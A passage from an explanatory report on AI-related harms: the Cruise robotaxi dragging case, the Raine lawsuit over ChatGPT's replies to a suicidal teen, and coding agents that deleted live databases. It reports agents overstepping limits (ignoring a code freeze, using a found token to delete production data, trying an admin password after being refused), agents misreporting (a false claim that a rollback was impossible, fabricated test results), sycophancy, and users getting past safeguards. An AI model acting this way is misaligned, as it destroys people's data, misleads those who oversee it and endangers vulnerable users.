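If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. That chance is tiny after a scrape with another car, but it was far from tiny here, seconds after a pedestrian had vanished from tracking and the car had struck something in front of it. Nothing in the published description suggests that the software estimated this chance. It relied on how it had classified the collision, and there was no later check to catch a wrong classification before the car moved.

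Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their approval before doing so, which would have blocked traffic for a few seconds.

The car's failure was separate from its designers' failure. The car made a mistake in the sense that its processing did not represent a person underneath it. Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed, so the system worked as designed. The design did not adequately provide for what the recall report calls a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV" (autonomous vehicle). Cruise estimated that all 950 units of the software had this defect.

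Koopman quotes Cruise staff defending the car by saying it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and calling the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was very unusual, and Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault might recur. But the designers only had to foresee that a car that has just hit something might have a person under it, which is an ordinary possibility after a collision. Although rare events are hard to list in advance, a safe default, such as staying still until someone has looked, doesn't require such a list. Cruise told regulators that with its updated software, the car would have stayed where it was.

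### What Cruise told the regulators

The third failure was entirely human. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been in a position to know this by the time the company briefed officials later that morning. Staff planned to show officials the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter video that left out the dragging. Executives were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car and omitted the Nissan.

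Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. NHTSA requires the first within a day of a serious driverless crash and an update on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report of 3 November. NHTSA did receive the full video on 3 October, before the one-day report arrived.

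California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023. The grounds in California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that Cruise tried to play the full video and the connection failed, though a forensic search could not determine which version the DMV saw. On either account, the DMV did not hear about the dragging from Cruise on the day it saw the footage.

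It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent. That November, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is stronger evidence than the earlier finding, which came from the company's own lawyers and relied mainly on employees' recollections and internal documents. Cruise made the admission as part of a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms for three years.

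Cruise paid small fines of $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which was the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). All three penalties were for what Cruise had said or left out, not for the dragging itself. The woman reportedly reached a settlement with the company, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident* (2024).

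The commercial damage was much greater. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA closed its investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, citing the recall. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, partly because of the time and money it would need (GM, 2024).

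### How such cars compare with human drivers

Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. That is too little data to estimate the injury rate precisely. If injuries happen at random at a steady rate, one in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. The count also depends on what qualifies as an injury, since NHTSA had opened its investigation after two reports of Cruise crashes involving pedestrians.

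Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as people. If r is the human death rate per mile, the fleet needs n miles such that

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05,

because a fleet no better than human drivers would then have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n comes to about 275 million. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparisons of injuries need far fewer miles.

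Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most detailed figures. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same cities and on similar types of road. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and counted them regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the last figure is based on very few crashes. None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo's own figures to September 2025, covering 127 million miles, show a similar gap.

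Most of the researchers behind these studies work for Waymo, and comparing its cars with human drivers requires assumptions. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, whereas people often don't tell the police about theirs, so the researchers adjusted the human injury rate upwards. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than an attentive driver. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they don't depend on police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers. The reduction was still 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Only large errors in the benchmarks could explain gaps of this size, so it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars injure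 fewer people per mile where they operate. This conclusion doesn't extend to Cruise, whose software was different.

### School buses and children

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles in December, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, began its own inquiry. Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally too. Comparing them fairly with Waymo's cars would require the number of violations per stopped bus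 encountered, which the crash studies don't measure.

That same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving cautiously enough near a school with children around. Koopman made a similar criticism of Cruise, that braking fast is a poor substitute for slowing down when people are nearby.

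### Whether a better average answers the complaint

Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars would injure eight over the same distance, two of them in ways that no attentive person would. Banning the cars because of those two would mean accepting 92 more injuries. Familiar errors can hurt people just as badly as new ones, as in the Nissan driver's hit-and-run. Average harm over a given distance is the right measure for deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all. By that measure, a strange error counts no more than an ordinary one that does the same damage.

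The woman dragged under the Cruise car can accept every figure about averages and still object that the car did something an attentive driver would not have done. Exponent agrees that such a driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Her objection is to a particular defect, and whether it was excusable depends on how foreseeable it was and how hard it would have been to prevent. Waiting a few seconds would have prevented the dragging. The injuries that driverless cars avoid elsewhere don't make that wait any harder to build in, so they don't justify leaving it out.

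Every Cruise car with the recalled software shared the defect. In principle one update could fix them all, although the buses in Austin show that an update may not work the first time. Once a company knows of such a defect, its past safety record is a poor guide to whether its cars should stay on the road. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive nevertheless justified keeping the fleet running by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. Cruise did not pause all of its driverless cars until 26 October, more than three weeks after its engineers had learned of the dragging.

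## ChatGPT's replies to users at risk of suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had been using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for hours a day when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They argue that GPT-4o, the model he was using, deepened his suicidal thoughts and gave him information that helped him act on them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

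Most of what is public about the conversations comes from the two sides' court filings. These are claims by parties with a stake in the outcome, and no court has found either version to be true. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists helplines in other countries.)

### What Adam's parents allege

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness, and then about suicide. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often until after two in the morning. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and presented itself as the friend who knew him best. They also say that when he wrote that he wanted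 to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT told him not to.

The family's lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025). OpenAI's moderation system, separate software that scores messages for risky content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

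The six-to-one ratio of mentions is weaker evidence than it seems, because replies that give a suicide helpline's number also mention suicide. The flags are stronger evidence. OpenAI's staff could hardly have read every flagged message from every user, but repeated high scores on one teenager's account are much rarer. The Raines say that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him, although they already blocked requests for copyrighted text.

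The Raines say that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time. If so, the company had the warning signs while Adam was alive. Scores computed later by running the transcripts through the same software would show only that a warning had been possible. The family also says that the software gave the last photograph he uploaded a score of 0% for self-harm risk, though months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

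### How training rewards agreement

The human ratings that serve as a chatbot's proxy objective typically come from people comparing two replies to the same message. A second model, called a reward model, then learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to prefer either reply, and a two-point lead for A means that they prefer A about 88% of the time. Further training adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. If raters tend to like being agreed with, the reward model gives higher scores to replies that agree with the user, and the chatbot learns sycophancy even though no one asked for it.

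*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they still rated those replies as better and trusted the model more.

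On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

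In a made-up example, a user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful. One of two possible replies questions the decision, and the other praises it.

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total at 90% main, 10% thumbs | Total at 60% main, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the decision | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Praises the decision | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

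The change in weights is enough to make the model praise people for stopping their medication, even though neither reply has changed and no engineer has told it to. OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its checks and went ahead with the release.

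The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about an update released in late April, two weeks after Adam died, so that update can't have affected him. It is still evidence that OpenAI's methods could produce a sycophantic model and that its checks could miss one. We would need Adam's own transcripts to establish whether the version he used was dangerously sycophantic.

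### Memory and long conversations

GPT-4o could also save details from one conversation and use them in later ones, and OpenAI switched this memory feature on by default. Memory can make a chatbot safer, because a user's age and earlier mentions of suicide are reasons for more caution in later replies. It can also make the chatbot's agreement more persuasive, because the replies draw on what the user cares about and fears. Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT used the details it had stored about Adam to keep him engaged. In its account of the April update, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of this happening generally.

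On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged another weakness, writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in its statement, but a likely one is that the model computes each new word from all the text before it. At the start of a conversation, there is little text to outweigh the model's training on how to respond to a person in crisis. After hundreds of messages in an intimate, accepting tone, the most probable reply continues in that tone. Developers have also traditionally trained and tested models mostly on short exchanges, so the safety training may not have covered anything like a conversation of that length.

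Length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Raines say that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If half of those were ChatGPT's replies, a safeguard that works 99.9% of the time would have about a 28% chance of failing at least once in a single day, and about a 96% chance over ten such days. An error rate that looks negligible in a test of single questions can therefore make a failure likely for the heaviest users, who may well be among the most vulnerable.

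When testers asked GPT-4o one harmful question at a time, it scored perfectly on handling requests for self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published alongside GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, in August 2025, it scored 73.5%. The two tests probably differed in difficulty as well as length, so the whole drop can't be attributed to longer conversations. But the perfect score was clearly a poor guide to how the model would behave in ordinary use.

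### The charge of deliberate design

The Raines' lawyers call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and base much of their case on changes to the written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, which OpenAI now calls the Model Spec. From 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI told it to provide "a space for users to feel heard and understood" when they discussed suicide and, according to the complaint, never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

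The family reads these changes as a decision to put engagement ahead of safety. They can also be read more charitably, since someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets back "I can't answer that" may stop confiding, and crisis counsellors don't hang up when a caller mentions suicide. By the Raines' own account, the new rules still required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm and to provide crisis resources. Staying in the conversation was defensible, but it is much harder to defend doing so with a model that could not reliably withhold dangerous information over hundreds of messages.

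According to the complaint, the rules also conflicted with each other. ChatGPT had to refuse requests related to suicide, but also had to "assume best intentions" and was not supposed to ask users to clarify what they meant. If that is accurate, users could get past the refusal by giving an innocent-sounding explanation.

As evidence of the February rule change's effect, the Raines point out that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. But a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules, and one person's record can't separate the two explanations.

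The family also alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o's launch. They say he moved it forward to 13 May 2024, a day ahead of a Google announcement, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted longer. Some of this rests on press reports and statements by former employees. If true, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI was careless about risks in general, but not that anyone intended the model to answer a suicidal boy as it allegedly did. By the family's account, people chose the features and the rules, while training and the long conversation determined the particular replies. On that account, the replies were the system's own decisions, but people bear a large share of the fault, as in the case of the hospital risk score.

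### OpenAI's answer and the dispute over misuse

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but saying that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it (Carrier Management, 2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

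The company places some of the responsibility on Adam and others. According to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, its filing cites his "failure to heed warnings", his attempts to get around the safeguards, and other people's failure to respond to his distress. PolitiFact adds that he had broken the terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

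OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) also says that the family's excerpts lacked context and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The full record matters to both sides, because a hundred referrals to help could be most of what ChatGPT wrote about suicide or a small fraction of it.

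The referrals are evidence in the company's favour, because they make it implausible that ChatGPT pushed Adam towards suicide throughout. Someone who ignores good advice a hundred times might also have died whatever else the chatbot had written. But the referrals also show that ChatGPT could detect that he was in danger, which makes the alleged replies in between harder to call an unavoidable oversight. The Cruise software had no representation of a person under the car, whereas the text ChatGPT was processing showed the danger, if the excerpts are accurate.

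The argument from the terms of use is weaker. "Misuse" usefully describes someone who uses a system to harm other people against the developer's wishes, but a suicidal teenager is the person the safeguards exist to protect. OpenAI must have expected such users, because it had trained the model to give them crisis numbers. Breaking the terms may matter under contract law, but it has little bearing on whether the product was reasonably safe for people who were bound to use it.

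Circumvention of safeguards deserves more weight. If Adam disguised a request as something harmless, he partly determined the answer, much as a person who plants text in a document partly determines what an AI agent reading it does next. That could explain some of the information he received, but not the reply that discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of his plans, since he had openly said why he wanted them to see it.

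California law now stops companies from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously, but nothing in OpenAI's answer depends on that plea.

### How many people at risk use ChatGPT

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the shares have stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in definition could change these numbers a lot.

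The estimate includes people in danger who talk to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the danger. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 80,000 people in a group of 900 million would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them will have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before they died, so lawsuits over individual deaths, however disturbing the transcripts, can't establish whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

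A direct test would compare similar people who do and don't use the chatbot. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to use a sycophantic model, so the evidence is indirect.

### Studies of replies, delusions and dependence

A team led by Ryan McBain of RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, had 13 clinicians rate the risk of answering each, and put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. According to Fortune (2025), all three regularly refused the six most dangerous questions, which McBain found relatively reassuring. They were less consistent on the next most dangerous group, where ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of the questions, Claude to 69% and Gemini to 20%. The study used single questions, where safeguards work best, so it may well understate the problem in long conversations.

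*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations, each with 12 messages from a user whose beliefs grew steadily more detached from reality. The models tended to go along with the delusions. In 51 of the 128 conversations, about 40%, the model never suggested getting help or intervened in any other way. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the danger. Because the users were scripted, the test shows that models give such replies but can't show whether the replies make people more deluded.

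Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often a worsening of delusions. The true number could be higher, because psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may talk obsessively to a chatbot that hasn't contributed to the psychosis.

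The same problem affects the best-known study of dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the voice modes and conversation types, whose effects were small and mixed.

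### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and symptoms of anxiety fell by 31% among those with anxiety, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. Comparison with a waiting list can exaggerate an effect, because people on the list have little reason to expect improvement. Therabot also differed from ChatGPT in that clinicians had helped to write its training material and staff monitored its messages.

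For general-purpose and companion chatbots, most of the evidence comes from users' own reports. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said, without being asked directly, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had turned to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found the advice helpful. People also find sycophantic replies helpful, so the 93% figure is weak evidence of any benefit to health. The Replika users' accounts are harder to dismiss, although the survey had no comparison group and people harmed by the app may have stopped using it.

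Together, the studies make it credible that a chatbot could worsen the condition of some vulnerable users and improve that of others, but they can't establish whether chatbots help more than they harm overall. Even a net benefit would not answer the Raines' complaint, which is about particular replies that OpenAI could have prevented without withdrawing anything that helps other people.

### How newer models perform

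In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the original GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The company also claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations. OpenAI ran these tests against its own standards and chose difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The clinicians who graded the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

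The gap between short and long exchanges persists in Anthropic's published results for its Claude models. In December 2025 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of test conversations with several turns. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

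In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents about signs of danger. In February 2026, it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted person to notify, described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Allegations about a later death suggest that the problem didn't end with GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias into bleak philosophical discussions, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked in late March whether he should kill himself. ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-4o by then, so those replies presumably came from a newer model. Tech Justice Law (2026),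 which represents the family, also alleges that he had no history of mental illness. If so, the argument about earlier risk factors would be much weaker in his case than in Adam's.

### The other lawsuits

Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). In February 2026 the San Francisco court combined twelve cases, including the Raines', into a single proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

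Later lawsuits also allege that ChatGPT worsened users' delusions. In one, a man's family says that it fed his delusions before a murder-suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that case in favor of a similar one in state court. This procedural ruling did not address whether the allegations were true. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder sued, claiming that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

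Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitated emotion manipulate users into spending more time with it. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

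An earlier case against another company might have resolved some of the legal questions. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the role-play chatbot Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parties settled in January 2026. According to Mondaq, the court had not yet ruled on the merits or decided whether the chatbot counted as a product.

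The Raines' case now depends partly on the same point. By December 2026 it was one of 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules of product liability would not apply. The families reply that features such as simulated intimacy are defects in a product's design.

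## Coding agents that deleted companies' live data

A coding agent can do harm directly because software executes the commands it writes, whereas a chatbot's reply can do harm only through the person who reads it. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a customer's live database without being asked to delete anything. In April 2026 another agent did the same to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses.

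### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was experimenting with Replit's agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days using it to build an interface for a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the contacts anyway. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* puts the loss at the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

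It is less clear what obstacle, if any, the agent had run into. The best-known explanation is the agent's own statement, reported by SFist (2025), that it had "panicked". Its access to the data is easier to establish. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one real users depend on. The agent could therefore reach live data from where it was supposed to be writing and testing code.

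The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin had some warning of this. In the thread announcing the loss, he wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. But Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the rollback restored the data. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, Masad apologised, refunded Lemkin, promised to isolate the agent from production systems and conceded that the deletion "should never be possible".

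### PocketOS and a token with too much access

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes his company's case in detail. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

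The agent needed an API token for this, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens were available, but that the easiest way to create a token produced one covering the whole account. Each side is partly right. According to Railway, its ordinary tokens could be limited to one project or environment, but not to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token limited to the staging environment would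 probably still have protected the live data.

The backups that Railway kept in the volume seemed to have been deleted too, which left Crane with a three-month-old copy. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything more. But it had separate disaster backups at another site, and it later reported that PocketOS had all its data back. Railway also changed its API, the interface through which programs send it requests, so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard for human users.

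### What the agents wrote afterwards

Replit's agent wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", and cited a rule against running destructive commands the user hasn't requested.

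Some of the agent's explanation can be checked. A session log would show whether it had looked up how volumes work before deleting one, and Crane confirms that the rules it cited match the instructions it was working under. The agent's account of its motives is much weaker evidence, because a language model has no reliable way to inspect the computation behind its earlier output. It predicts its explanations word by word, like any other text. The user had already told the agent that the database was destroyed and demanded reasons, so an admission of haste was a likely reply whatever had produced the command. Sycophancy may also make such an admission more likely, since a user who accuses an agent of recklessness will tend to prefer a reply that agrees.

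The false claim about the rollback shows that an agent's report can be wrong even about a simple fact. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records fabricated test results and fake data, but these don't prove the reported "cover-up" at Replit, because an agent can invent records for reasons other than hiding a deletion.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can influence the action, but it can also mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which changing the model's situation changed its answers, while the model wrote a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. A more reliable method is to rerun the task many times with one feature altered, as Wang, Alam and colleagues did when they removed the hazards from their rebuilt incidents. If the Cursor agent stopped deleting volumes once the credentials matched, that would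 be good evidence that the mismatch had caused the deletion.

### How a small task becomes a deletion

Users usually give an agent a goal and leave it to work out the steps. Engineers routinely delete a broken test system and build a new one, so this is a natural step for a model to propose. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo described asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one and left an empty disk. OpenAI warns that even "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

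The agent may then find that it lacks permission. An employee who was refused access would usually stop and ask, but an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may look for another way in. Kaya and colleagues tested this by hiding an administrator's password in a database and giving small open-weight models accounts with limited rights. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected a command, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the password. In the one task designed to tempt them, the agents never found the password. They guessed at administrator logins instead in 127 of 288 trials, and every attempt failed.

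An agent with enough access can still misjudge what a command will affect. The volume in Crane's case had an identifier made of letters and digits, which did not show that a business depended on it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, similarly mistook a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

Railway's API carried out the command at PocketOS immediately, as it did any request with a valid token. Railway had designed it this way for deployment scripts, whose writers decide in advance what to delete, but an agent can decide what to delete while it is running.

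### How often agents overstep

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, each of which gave the agent a chance to do more than the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a company's live credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. The table shows the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action for three models that the researchers tried in every product.

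| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

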